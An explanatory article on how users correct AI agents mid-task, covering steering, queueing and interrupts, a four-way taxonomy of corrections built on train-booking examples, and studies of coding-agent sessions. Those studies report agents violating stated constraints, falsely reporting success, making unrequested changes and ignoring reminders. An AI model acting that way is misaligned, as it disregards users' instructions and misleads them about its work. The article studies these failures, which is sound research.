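# Correcting an AI agent mid-task: clarifying what is wanted versus correcting what it believes

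## What happens when someone corrects an agent that is already working?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools may search the web, edit files, run programs or make purchases, and one request can lead to dozens of calls before the agent reports back. The user can often watch, and may see the work going wrong while there is still time to change it. Several widely used agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, accept a correction at that point without restarting. The correction may concern the task's goal, its limits, a fact the agent relies on, or the agent's next action.

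Most public documentation on this concerns agents that write software, but an errand is an easier example to follow. Suppose a person has asked an agent to book a trip. The agent has searched the timetable, chosen the 6:10 train and filled in the booking, and is about to buy the ticket. The person sees this and wants to intervene.

### The loop, the context and the harness

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends text to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the text and sends it all back. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

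Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works the same way. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first calls a command to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again, and replies in plain text that all three pass. Similarly, the booking agent would search a timetable, perhaps check fares, and buy a ticket.

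The model's context is everything it can read at a given step: the instructions, its own earlier output and the tool results. In Codex, according to Bolin, each new prompt contains the previous one word for word, with new material at the end. The context grows at every step until the software replaces it with a shorter summary, a process developers call compaction. Codex's requests are also stateless, so the model retains nothing from one call to the next except what is in the context.

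The harness is the software around the model. It runs tool calls, delivers the person's messages and prompts for permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word in much the same sense, for the layer that provides the tools and manages the context. The model only produces text, so a ticket is bought when the harness runs a purchase call that the model has written. A person who wants to stop the purchase of the 6:10 ticket can therefore change the text the model will read next or block the call the harness is about to run.

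From here on, "turn" means, as in Bolin, everything between a person's message and the agent's closing reply, however many tool calls that takes. In its developer kit, Anthropic instead counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn.

### From the keyboard to the model

When a person sends a correction such as "not the 6:10", the model is probably writing its next output, or the harness is waiting for a tool to finish. A model receives its context at the start of a call, so the correction can't affect its output until another call begins.

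GitHub documents how a correction reaches the model for developers who build on its Copilot agent. The harness holds the message in a queue, then inserts it into the conversation just before the next request to the model, which receives it "as a new user message". GitHub calls this steering and describes it as best-effort. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the correction takes effect only after that call completes, so if the call buys a ticket for the 6:10, the correction comes too late to stop the purchase. If the turn ends before the harness can insert the message, the message moves to the queue for the next turn.

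OpenAI offers something similar for programs that call its models directly, though only with the GPT-6 family. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, the server finishes the current piece of output and any tool work already running on OpenAI's side, then starts a new response that includes the update. The server's "accepted" notice means only that the message is in the queue, so showing the user a tick at that point would overstate what has happened.

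In OpenAI's design, if the agent is waiting for a tool result from the developer's own application, a correction waits too, and the server places it just before that result. Suppose the person corrects a fact during a timetable search, writing that the 6:10 train no longer runs. The model would read the correction first and, right after it, a search result that may still list the train.

Steering is one of three ways to deliver a message. Another is to queue the message until the turn ends. In GitHub's kit, queueing is the default, and each queued message starts its own full turn, in the order sent. GitHub recommends queueing for extra jobs, such as updating the documentation once the code is done. Queueing would not help with the 6:10, because the agent would buy the ticket before reading the objection.

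The remaining option is a hard interrupt. For agents that run on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic's *Session event stream* says the developer's program sends an interrupt, followed by a message with the new direction. A model response in progress stops immediately, although running tool calls can delay the interrupt. The turn then ends, and the next one starts with the new message. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions, whereas typing a correction and pressing Enter lets the call finish first.

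Interrupting an agent does not undo what it has already done. Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code* warns of this for file edits, terminal commands and changes to outside services. The choice between steering the agent and stopping it therefore depends mostly on how much harm its next action would do. Microsoft's *Get an agent back on track* advises steering when the current approach is "safe but incorrect" and stopping at once when the agent is about to do something unsafe or destructive. Buying a nonrefundable ticket seems closer to the second situation.

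The names and keys vary by product, as OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* and *Codex App Server* show alongside *Queue steering* (August 2026) from Kiro, another coding agent.

| Product | Message goes in during the turn | Message waits for the turn to end | Person stops the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot developer kit (GitHub) | "immediate" mode | "enqueue" mode, the default | Abort the turn |
| VS Code chat (Microsoft) | Steer with Message, the default | Add to Queue | Stop and Send |
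| Codex (OpenAI; interrupt from OpenAI) | Enter | Tab | An interrupt request from the client program |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's *Interactive mode*) | Enter, while tool calls are running | Slash commands (most) and shell commands | Esc |
| Kiro (Kiro) | Enter in steer mode, the default | Enter in queue mode | Ctrl+C or Esc |

The word "queue" can be misleading. Claude Code shows a message typed during work as queued, but Anthropic explains that the harness passes it to the model within the same turn, as soon as the running tool calls finish. GitHub would call that steering. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot has no separate queue, so anything the person types while the agent works counts as steering. Anyone comparing logs from several products has to check when the model first received a correction, which may be later than when the person pressed Enter.

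### The message carries no label

A typed correction usually reaches the model as more text, whichever way it is sent. Bolin shows that a user message in Codex has a type ("message"), a role ("user") and the text itself. The role indicates how much weight the model should give the content, with system messages first, then those of the developer, the user and the model itself, but not whether the person is stating a goal, forbidding something or reporting a fact. OpenAI's steering event accepts only the event type, the ID of the response to steer and the input. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a general-purpose assistant that follows the usual design. It lists three reasons a user may want to step in (a misunderstanding, an additional constraint, a wrong direction), and the assistant handles all three the same way, by adding the follow-up as a user message before the next model step.

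The sample corrections in the documentation are ambiguous. In GitHub's example, the person has asked for a login system based on sessions and then writes, "Actually, use JWT tokens instead of sessions". Sessions and tokens are two ways of keeping a user logged in. The person may now prefer tokens, may be following a company policy that forbids sessions, or may have learned that the servers cannot share session data. The sentence fits all three explanations, and "not the 6:10" would be ambiguous in the same way.

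Channels with more authority than the user's also don't separate corrections about what is wanted from corrections about what is true. On some Claude models, a developer can send a system-level message mid-session. Anthropic suggests using it both for "revised constraints" and for information fetched at runtime, and the sample message states a fact, the user's time zone. Codex comes closer to separating the two. Bolin reports that its harness adds a developer message about the new permissions when someone changes them during a conversation, and a user message describing the new environment when the working directory changes. But the harness writes these messages itself, about its own settings, and doesn't sort what the person types in this way.

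According to OpenAI, a steering message in Codex cannot change the sandbox policy, the limits that the harness enforces on the agent's commands. A prohibition typed into the conversation, such as "No departures before 7:00", is therefore a request that the model may or may not follow. To make it binding, someone has to put a rule in the harness. Anthropic provides hooks for this, which are pieces of code that run before a tool call and can change or block it. A hook on the purchase tool could refuse every ticket that departs before 7:00, however the model interpreted the message.

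Without a label, the model has to work out the kind of correction from the wording and the situation. At least one developer trains its model to do this. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent whose training runs include messages that arrive mid-task, such as clarified requirements, corrected facts, limits on sources and tools, and side questions that should not change the task. If a message materially changes the objective, the required deliverables or the conditions for accepting the result, the system starts what its developers call a new task contract and keeps any earlier work that is still valid. It answers questions about progress briefly while it continues working.

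Researchers do not agree on the categories, either. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of agents that navigate websites, divides interruptions into additions, revisions and retractions, according to how they change the original request. "Arriving rested matters" and "no departures before 7:00" would probably both count as additions, although the first states a value and the second a prohibition. News that a train no longer runs has no obvious place among these categories, because the request has not changed.

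### When the person changes the call itself

An action edit goes through the harness instead. *Handle approvals and user input* describes how this works in Anthropic's developer kit. The model writes a tool call, and if no existing rule covers it, the harness pauses and sends the tool's name and inputs to the application, which can show them to the person. The person may approve the call, reject it, or approve it with changes. In the booking example, the person would see a purchase call for the 6:10, change it to the 9:00 and approve it, and the harness would then run the altered call.

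A person can correct an agent without sending the model a message. Anthropic notes that when the person approves an action with changes, Claude "sees the result but isn't told you changed anything". The booking agent would ask for the 6:10 and then read a confirmation for the 9:00. If the person rejects the action instead, the harness returns their explanation to the model in place of a tool result. Rejecting the purchase with the comment "I'd rather sleep" is therefore another typed correction, made at the approval step.

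The pause also gives the person time to make a correction. A steering message may arrive too late, but the harness will hold a call for approval indefinitely. This helps only with calls that need approval. Anthropic says that in recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the person. As a result, many calls run before anyone can edit them. Some approval screens also don't allow edits. The decisions OpenAI lists for a command in Codex are forms of accepting, declining and cancelling, with no option to rewrite the command.

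### Four corrections to one booking

Back at the pending ticket, the person has four different things they might do.

They can tell the agent that arriving rested matters to them. This is a *goal clarification*, in which the person says what they want or how much they value it. They don't mention a specific train, so the agent has to work out that a 6:10 departure means a short night.

The person can forbid departures before 7:00. An *added constraint* like this rules out some actions whatever their benefit, so the 6:10 is excluded even if its fare is a bargain. The agent doesn't need to know why the person dislikes early trains.

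The person can say that the operator has withdrawn the 6:10 from the timetable. This is a *fact correction*, a statement about the world that contradicts what the agent believed. The person still wants the same things from the trip, but the agent was planning around a train that does not run.

Or they can open the pending booking and replace the 6:10 with the 9:00. This is an *action edit*, a change the person makes to a plan step or tool call before the agent carries it out. It changes this purchase without telling the agent why.

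After any of the four corrections, the agent may well buy a ticket for the 9:00, and the purchase record would look the same each time. Real corrections are often less clear-cut. Someone who types "take the 9:00 instead" names an action, much as an action edit does, but the model receives the words as ordinary text. The agent still has to write the new call itself, and it may add a reason the person never gave.

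## Why does it matter whether a correction changes a goal, a constraint, a belief or an action?

All four corrections can lead the agent to book the same 9:00 train, so the difference between them appears only in the agent's next decision. If the agent has learned that the person dislikes early starts, it should probably book a later train home as well, but it has no reason to if it has learned only that the 6:10 no longer runs. A simple model of how an agent chooses explains these differences.

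### The decision model

Suppose the agent considers every action it is permitted to take, estimates how well each would turn out, and picks the best. In symbols, it picks the action *a* from the permitted set *A* with the highest expected value:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × V(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, P(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to that state, and V(*a*, *s*) is how much the person would value the result of *a* in it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a noisier version of this model to infer people's preferences from their choices. The simulated agent is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones, and its beliefs and preferences are separate terms in the model.

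A goal clarification changes *V*. An added constraint removes actions from *A*. A fact correction changes *P*. An action edit leaves all three unchanged and replaces the action calculated from them.

We can use this sum to work out what an agent would do next if it had taken in the correction and nothing more, then judge its actual behaviour against that. A language model doesn't have to compute anything like the sum itself.

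Earlier agent designs used a similar division. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, generate an agent's goals from the four components in their title. Beliefs correspond to fact corrections, obligations to constraints and desires to goal clarifications. Intentions are a looser match for action edits, since an intention can cover much more than one tool call. The designer also has to decide which component takes priority when two conflict. Desires override obligations in what Broersen and colleagues call a selfish agent, and obligations override desires in a social agent. An added constraint needs the social ordering, because an agent that breaks a ban to get a low fare is treating the ban as a preference.

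### Three more train bookings

Suppose the 6:10 costs 40 euros and the 9:00 costs 70, and the trip is worth the same to the person on either train. Before any correction, the agent picks the 6:10 because it is 30 euros cheaper. Now suppose a goal clarification tells the agent that the person would pay 50 euros to avoid leaving before 7:00. The 6:10 now effectively costs 90 euros, so the agent picks the 9:00.

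The agent then faces three more decisions: (a) the same outbound trip next week, at the same fares; (b) a return trip at 6:30 for 30 euros or at 8:30 for 60 euros; and (c) the same return trip, but with the 8:30 costing 90 euros.

| Decision | Goal clarification | Added constraint | Fact correction | Action edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original booking | 40 + 50 = 90 against 70: **9:00** | 6:10 forbidden: **9:00** | 6:10 not running: **9:00** | Person enters the **9:00** |
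| (a) Same trip next week | 40 + 50 = 90 against 70: **9:00** | 6:10 forbidden: **9:00** | 6:10 not running: **9:00** | 40 against 70: **6:10** |
| (b) Return, 8:30 at 60 | 30 + 50 = 80 against 60: **8:30** | 6:30 forbidden: **8:30** | 30 against 60: **6:30** | 30 against 60: **6:30** |
| (c) Return, 8:30 at 90 | 30 + 50 = 80 against 90: **6:30** | 6:30 forbidden: **8:30** | 30 against 90: **6:30** | 30 against 90: **6:30** |

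No two columns are the same. The edit column differs from all the others for next week's trip. The fact column differs from the goal and constraint columns for the return in (b), and the goal and constraint columns differ from each other when the fare is raised in (c).

The goal column assumes the person would pay 50 euros to avoid an early start. Any figure between 30 and 60 would give the same answers, because the later train costs 30 euros more in (b) and 60 more in (c). Above 60, the goal clarification would lead to the same decisions as the constraint in all of these cases, and below 30 it would not have changed even the original booking. A person who writes "arriving rested matters to me" gives no figure, so the agent has to guess one, and a bad guess can lead it to treat the preference as a ban or ignore it. A constraint removes the need to guess, but it can make the person overpay,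 as in (c), where they spend 60 euros more to avoid an early start when they would have paid only 50.

The fact column assumes that the operator has withdrawn the train for good and that the agent fully believes it. Suppose instead that the agent is unsure, the trip is worth 200 euros and tickets are nonrefundable. If the agent gives the 6:10 a probability *p* of running, a ticket for it has an expected value of 200*p* − 40 euros, while the 9:00 is worth 200 − 70 = 130. The early train is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.85. If the correction lowers *p* below that, the agent should switch trains, even if it still thinks the person is probably wrong about the timetable.

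The edit column describes an agent that infers nothing from the change. If the agent instead guessed the person's reason, its later choices would match one of the other columns, depending on the guess.

### Shopping lists and direction of fit

A shopping example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, helps to explain why correcting a fact differs from the other three kinds of correction. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists might be identical, but they are used for different purposes. Suppose the man has margarine in his basket and "butter" is on one of the lists. The mistake is in the list if it is the detective's, but in the shopping if it is his wife's, and then changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list would not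 correct it.

Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The world is supposed to match the wife's list, whereas the detective's list is supposed to match the world.

Goal clarifications and constraints work like the wife's list, in that the agent's actions should match them. If the person has forbidden departures before 7:00 and the agent buys the 6:10 ticket anyway, the purchase is the mistake. An action edit also makes the action match what the person wants, but it is like the wife swapping the margarine in the basket for butter herself and leaving the list alone. Whatever led the man to pick up margarine may lead him to do so again.

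A fact correction works like the detective's list. If the person writes that the 6:10 no longer runs, and it does, then the message is the mistake. The agent can check it against the timetable. It cannot look up whether the person minds getting up early, although it can ask. (How much the person's word should count against what the agent has observed is a separate question.)

According to the encyclopedia, desires are neither true nor false, but they may rest on beliefs that are true or false. Someone might forbid early departures because they mistakenly think the first metro to the station leaves at 7:00. Their constraint isn't false, and the agent should still obey it, but they might well lift it if the agent told them about the 5:30 metro.

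### Trying and being mistaken

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, makes a different distinction. He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without knowing that the person would mind. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to give the person what they wanted.

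By this standard, an agent is trying to help whether it books the 6:10 because its timetable is old or because it doesn't know the person hates early mornings. Clarifying the goal therefore also corrects a mistaken belief, in this case one about the person. But the agent's belief about the person's wishes determines V, while its belief about the timetable determines P, which is why the return trips in the table differ.

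None of the four corrections helps much if the agent isn't trying to do what the person wants. Suppose an agent knows about the early start and how much the person dislikes it, but books the 6:10 anyway because its training rewarded low spending. Restating the goal tells this agent nothing new. It may comply this time, but its motive wouldn't change.

At least one test of current agents separates errors about the task from errors about the world. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test for hallucinations in agents based on language models, distinguishes actions that are unfaithful to the task instructions from actions that misrepresent or ignore what the agent has observed. It groups goals with constraints, since pursuing an irrelevant goal and overstepping a limit both count as unfaithful to the instructions. This is enough for finding errors, but case (c) shows that it would be too coarse for checking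 whether an agent understood a correction.

### Why behaviour does not separate goals from beliefs

A person who sees the agent about to buy a ticket for the 6:10 can't tell from the purchase alone which mistake led to it. If the person swaps the ticket without comment, the agent can't tell which mistake it made either.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone walks to a vegetarian café by a longer route than necessary. They may be avoiding the doughnut shop on the shorter route because they know it would tempt them. Or they may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. In the model, if the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, the best explanation of the route is that they like noodles a lot. If they thought it was closed, the route is no evidence either way about whether they like noodles. An observer's inferences about the walker's tastes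 therefore depend on what the observer assumes about the walker's beliefs.

How much an action reveals about someone's preferences also depends on the state of the world. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a task in which someone walks past a Chinese and a Mexican restaurant, goes far enough to see whether a Japanese one is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the walk suggests that they like it best, then the Chinese, then the Mexican. If it is open, the same walk shows no clear order of preference.

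Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can settle such cases without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and errors. Any reward function can account for whatever the person does if it is paired with a suitable planner.

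A traveller who always buys the cheapest ticket may want to save money and be good at it, may buy it out of habit whatever they want, or may want to spend as much as possible and get it wrong every time. More data would not help to tell these explanations apart, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

The third explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, the explanation that a traveller wants to save and chooses well is about as simple as the explanation that the traveller wants the opposite and always chooses badly. The explanation by habit is among the simplest. An accurate account of a real person's biases would probably take a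 much longer program. The two conclude that the observer needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

Their planner covers everything between wanting and acting, including false beliefs. Economists have a narrower result about beliefs in particular. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) considers someone who maximises expected value, as in the model above, and an observer who knows all of their choices. If we replace the person's probabilities P(*s*) with any other non-zero probabilities P′(*s*), and multiply the value of every outcome in state *s* by P(*s*)/P′(*s*), each product of probability and value stays the same. Every choice therefore stays the same too, so the observer can't tell which set of probabilities and values the person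 has.

Tsakas's example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may well value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she values it three times as much in that case, her indifference implies a chance of only 75%. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found this theory, acknowledged the difficulty when he wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

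Tsakas's solution is to ask about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and may be getting either the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got, so her bets on that question reflect her beliefs and not her wishes. Those beliefs can then be used to infer what she thinks of his chances. The return trip in the example works in a similar way. Whether the 6:10 outbound train runs makes no difference to the trip home, so if the correction changes the agent's choice of return train, the agent has probably changed its view of what the person wants or allows.

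Researchers are still working out which assumptions are enough to infer a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring their preferences and shows that no guarantee is possible for others.

A written correction avoids much of this ambiguity, because a person who writes "the 6:10 no longer runs" has told the agent which belief to change. When a person makes an edit without explaining it, the agent has to work out whether the edit changes a goal, a constraint, a belief or only an action.

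### Messages that mix a fact with a request

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a database table that it believes is leftover test data, and the developer types "that table is in production", meaning that a live service uses it. The developer is stating a fact but obviously also wants the agent to stop.

In the decision model, the fact may be enough. If the agent already places a high value on keeping live services running, then learning that one depends on the table makes deletion look terrible. The prohibition is then a conclusion the agent draws for itself. The difference between the fact and a separate ban shows up only in other situations:

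- The agent already knew that the table was live and was deleting it as part of a planned migration. The fact adds nothing, so the message makes sense only as an objection to the plan.
- The agent needs to read from the table to write a report. The fact allows this, though the agent might take care not to slow the service down. A ban on touching the table would not.
- The agent comes across another live table. The fact was about one table only, whereas a rule against deleting production tables covers both.
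- The team retires the service a month later. The fact is no longer true, and the reason for keeping the table goes with it. A ban stays in force until someone lifts it.

The four kinds of correction are best understood as different changes to the agent's decision rather than different kinds of sentence, and one message can make several of these changes at once. If an agent infers a prohibition from a fact in such a message, it would do well to keep both, so that it can drop the prohibition if the fact changes.

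Listeners also have to infer more from statements than from orders. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, compares "The salt is here" with "Pass the salt", which are both about where the salt is or should be. In Chen's model, an order settles what the listener should do, while the listener has to combine a statement with something else they know. "Take the 9:00" settles which train the agent should book. After "the 6:10 no longer runs", the agent has to look at the other trains, and if it finds a 7:30 for 50 euros, it should book that one.

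Requests can also depend on beliefs the person doesn't state. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay their rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from their current account, which empties it and triggers overdraft fees. The person left out the card and the date because they wrongly assumed the chatbot would know about them. If they then write "my rent always goes on the credit card", they are both reporting a fact about past payments and adding to the goal.

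Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can recover such unstated goals in 500 artificial planning problems. They gave each model the person's mistaken picture of the situation, the correct picture, the plan the person had in mind and only some of the person's goals. Qwen3.5-27B, which did best in the results they compare, listed all the goals and nothing else in 52% of problems about planetary rovers but only 12% of problems about satellites. No model asked a question unprompted, although the prompts did ask for an answer outright. Prompting the models to ask questions helped considerably in some domains. These are fairly small models working on formal puzzles, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. Still, the models often failed to work out what the person wanted, even though they were given the person's false beliefs.

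### Is the split artificial?

A reasonable objection is that the four kinds of correction may be only different ways of talking, because for any single decision, one can describe each kind as another. Banning early trains has the same effect as penalizing them very heavily in the goal. Telling the agent that a train has been withdrawn has the same effect as forbidding it to take that train. Editing an action is the same as adding a constraint that allows only that action and lasts for one step.

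One working system corrects another agent without distinguishing mistaken goals from mistaken beliefs. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) describes an algorithm that watches another agent and sends it advice to repair its plan. The algorithm assumes that the other agent plans well and understands how its actions work, so it attributes every bad choice to a mistaken reward function. In one simulation, a person is leaving a building without knowing where the fires are. Most people would say the person is missing a fact, but the algorithm treats the advice "The center hallway is on fire" as a lower reward for walking through the hallway, including some parts that aren't burning. In the tests, scores improve substantially after the update.

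Research on signalling also supports the objection. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, notes that signals in the standard models are hybrids of statements and orders, as the philosopher David Lewis had already seen in 1969. Chen built a richer model to separate the two. In simulations, the sender and receiver often learned to coordinate perfectly, but each part of a message tracked one feature of the situation in only about a third of those cases. In that third, one part could serve as a marker for orders. The other pairs acted just as well without such a marker. Chen also concedes that one could interpret even the marked messages as statements throughout.

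Describing a correction as a change in belief or in action makes no difference until the next decision. If the fire in the hallway is out by the following morning, a person who believed the hallway was on fire will use it again once they hear the news, while a person who had only learned to avoid it has no reason to go back. Similarly, an agent that takes the withdrawal of the 6:10 train to mean that the person dislikes early trains gets the first booking right but then spends an extra 30 euros on the trip home. Tabrez and colleagues score each evacuation before and after the advice, so their shortcut doesn't have to work in a later evacuation.

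This reply has a limit, which follows from the results of Tsakas and of Armstrong and Mindermann. Any kind of correction could explain any row of bookings if we were free to assume odd enough preferences. For example, if the person minds early starts only on outbound trips, a goal clarification would produce exactly the bookings in the fact column. The table rules this out by assuming that an early start costs the person 50 euros in either direction, which is plausible for trains, but the bookings don't prove it. Anyone who uses further decisions to find out how an agent understood a correction has to make such assumptions, and should tell the agent about them beforehand, for instance by saying that the person dislikes early starts equally in both directions, if at all.

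## How well do agents adapt when a person restates the goal or adds a constraint?

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that developers most often object to a coding agent's actions because it broke an instruction they had already given. The study covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Most controlled tests instead examine what happens when a person changes the request partway through. Agents cope fairly well with one or two such changes and badly with many.

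### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and list the episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each claim, which left 16,118 of the 29,896 episodes. Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators searched 30 whole sessions for missed episodes and rated the list's completeness at 1.77 out of 2 on average.

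In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent violated a constraint that the developer had stated. In 26.95% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 11.56% it misdiagnosed the project, for example by blaming the cache for a build failure that came from a specific file. Episodes can have more than one label, and the other large groups are false reports of success and faulty code. A developer could respond to the first three mistakes by repeating the constraint, clarifying the goal and correcting the fact, respectively. This match is rough, because the labels describe the agent's mistake and not the developer's reply.

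Violated constraints and misread requests also have different causes. GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% of the violated constraints to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. Repeating such an instruction gives the agent no new information. Misread requests more often resulted from a gap in the request itself, which accounted for 44.10% of them. In one case, a developer asked for pagination, meaning page-by-page navigation, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling list. A clarification would have filled that gap. Forgetting seems to be a rare cause. GPT-5.4 attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to lost context, although a log may not show when a summary has dropped a constraint.

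Only 9.33% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer explicitly objected. The agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in the rest. The 91.49% figure needs some care because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer objected at some point, so the data exclude mistakes that an agent noticed before anyone complained.

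Counting only voiced complaints also affects the other shares. A developer who fixes a small bug in the editor without mentioning it leaves no record in the chat, but one whose explicit instruction the agent ignored will probably complain. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, so 38.33% may overstate how common violated constraints are among all mistakes. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but violated constraints made up a growing share of their objections, both in code editors and in command-line tools. That trend is harder to dismiss as a result of counting only voiced complaints.

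### How often people step in

People correct agents mostly after a turn has ended. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. An earlier release of the dataset supplied over a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, so the two studies overlap.

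Anthropic has published similar figures for interruptions. New users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving each action, so an interruption may take the place of a refusal at the approval step, and the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that they get worse results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts, so refusals are rare in any case.

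Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. Users who redirected the goal mid-session were much rarer, accounting for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0% of the others. A benchmark in which every user changes their mind therefore tests something that most of these developers did not do.

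### Reminding an agent of its instructions

The closest thing to a large test of reminders comes from Meta, where software gives them to the company's coding agents (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Wink*). At fixed intervals, the harness sends the record of the run to a separate model, which checks for departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and failing tool calls. If the model finds a problem, the harness adds written guidance to the agent's context, and the user doesn't see it. In one example, a user had asked for a specific review tool, but the agent started reading the code by hand. The guidance repeated the instruction, and the agent ran the tool.

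In 42,920 runs from before the system was in use, classifiers found that agents had failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of them and made unrequested changes in 6.62%. Using newer or larger models doesn't eliminate these failures. The rate of unfollowed instructions was 18.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% for Claude Opus 4.5.

When the system intervened once during a run, the agent recovered in 90.93% of all cases and in 87.83% of cases where it had departed from the user's instructions. When the system intervened several times, the agent recovered in 79.07% of all cases. A language model judged these outcomes, counting a run as recovered if the problem did not return in the next 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. Some of these agents would have recovered without help, as Nanda and colleagues saw when guidance arrived late.

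Comparisons with a control group show smaller effects. In one, the system checked for problems in every run but gave guidance in only some. It found a problem in 18.61% of checks in runs without guidance and 15.14% in runs with it, a reduction of about a fifth. This probably understates how well guidance works once a problem has started, because both figures include first occurrences, which no correction could have prevented.

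The other comparison was a 15-day A/B test on live traffic, with the system switched on for half of it:

| Measure | Change with automatic guidance |
|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | 4.2% lower (5.07% against 5.29%) |
| Tokens used per session | 5.3% lower |
| Interventions by engineers per session | 4.2% lower |
| Running time per session | 4.3% lower, not statistically significant |

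With automatic reminders, engineers still stepped in about 96 times for every 100 times they would have otherwise. The averages include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so a small change is not surprising, but the reminders clearly did not replace most human correction. Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of runs that had not recovered and found that the agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of them.

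A reminder from a person might work better or worse than one from software. Wink's guidance also covers loops and malformed tool calls, which have little to do with what the user wants. Still, the results fit the records of real sessions. In both, agents don't always follow an instruction that is in their context, and repeating it usually helps.

### Changing a web task partway through

The most detailed test of actual changes to a request is InterruptBench, the benchmark in *When Users Change Their Mind*. It uses 165 tasks on five websites, among them a shop, a map and a discussion forum. Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into an opening request and a follow-up message that together mean the same as the original, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. There are three versions of each task, which are easy to picture with train bookings:

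- *Addition.* The person asks for a train to Lyon, then adds that it has to arrive before noon.
- *Revision.* The person asks for a train to Lyon, then says they meant Marseille.
- *Retraction.* The person asks for a train to Lyon with a table seat, then says the seat doesn't matter.

The agent works through the opening request without interruption. The software then replays the first 60% of that run's actions, inserts the message and lets the agent continue. The agent keeps whatever it has already done, including text it has typed into forms.

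The main measure is a success curve, SR(*k*), the share of tasks that the agent completes within *k* actions after the message:

SR(*k*) = (number of tasks with τ ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks)

Here τ is the number of actions the agent needed after the message to satisfy the final request. If SR(10) is 0.5, the agent finished half of the tasks within ten actions of the correction. The curve distinguishes agents that adapt quickly from those that need many more actions. All the curves rise steeply until about ten actions and then flatten, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't. With additions, Opus 4.5 had finished about 50% of the tasks after ten actions and 55% after thirty.

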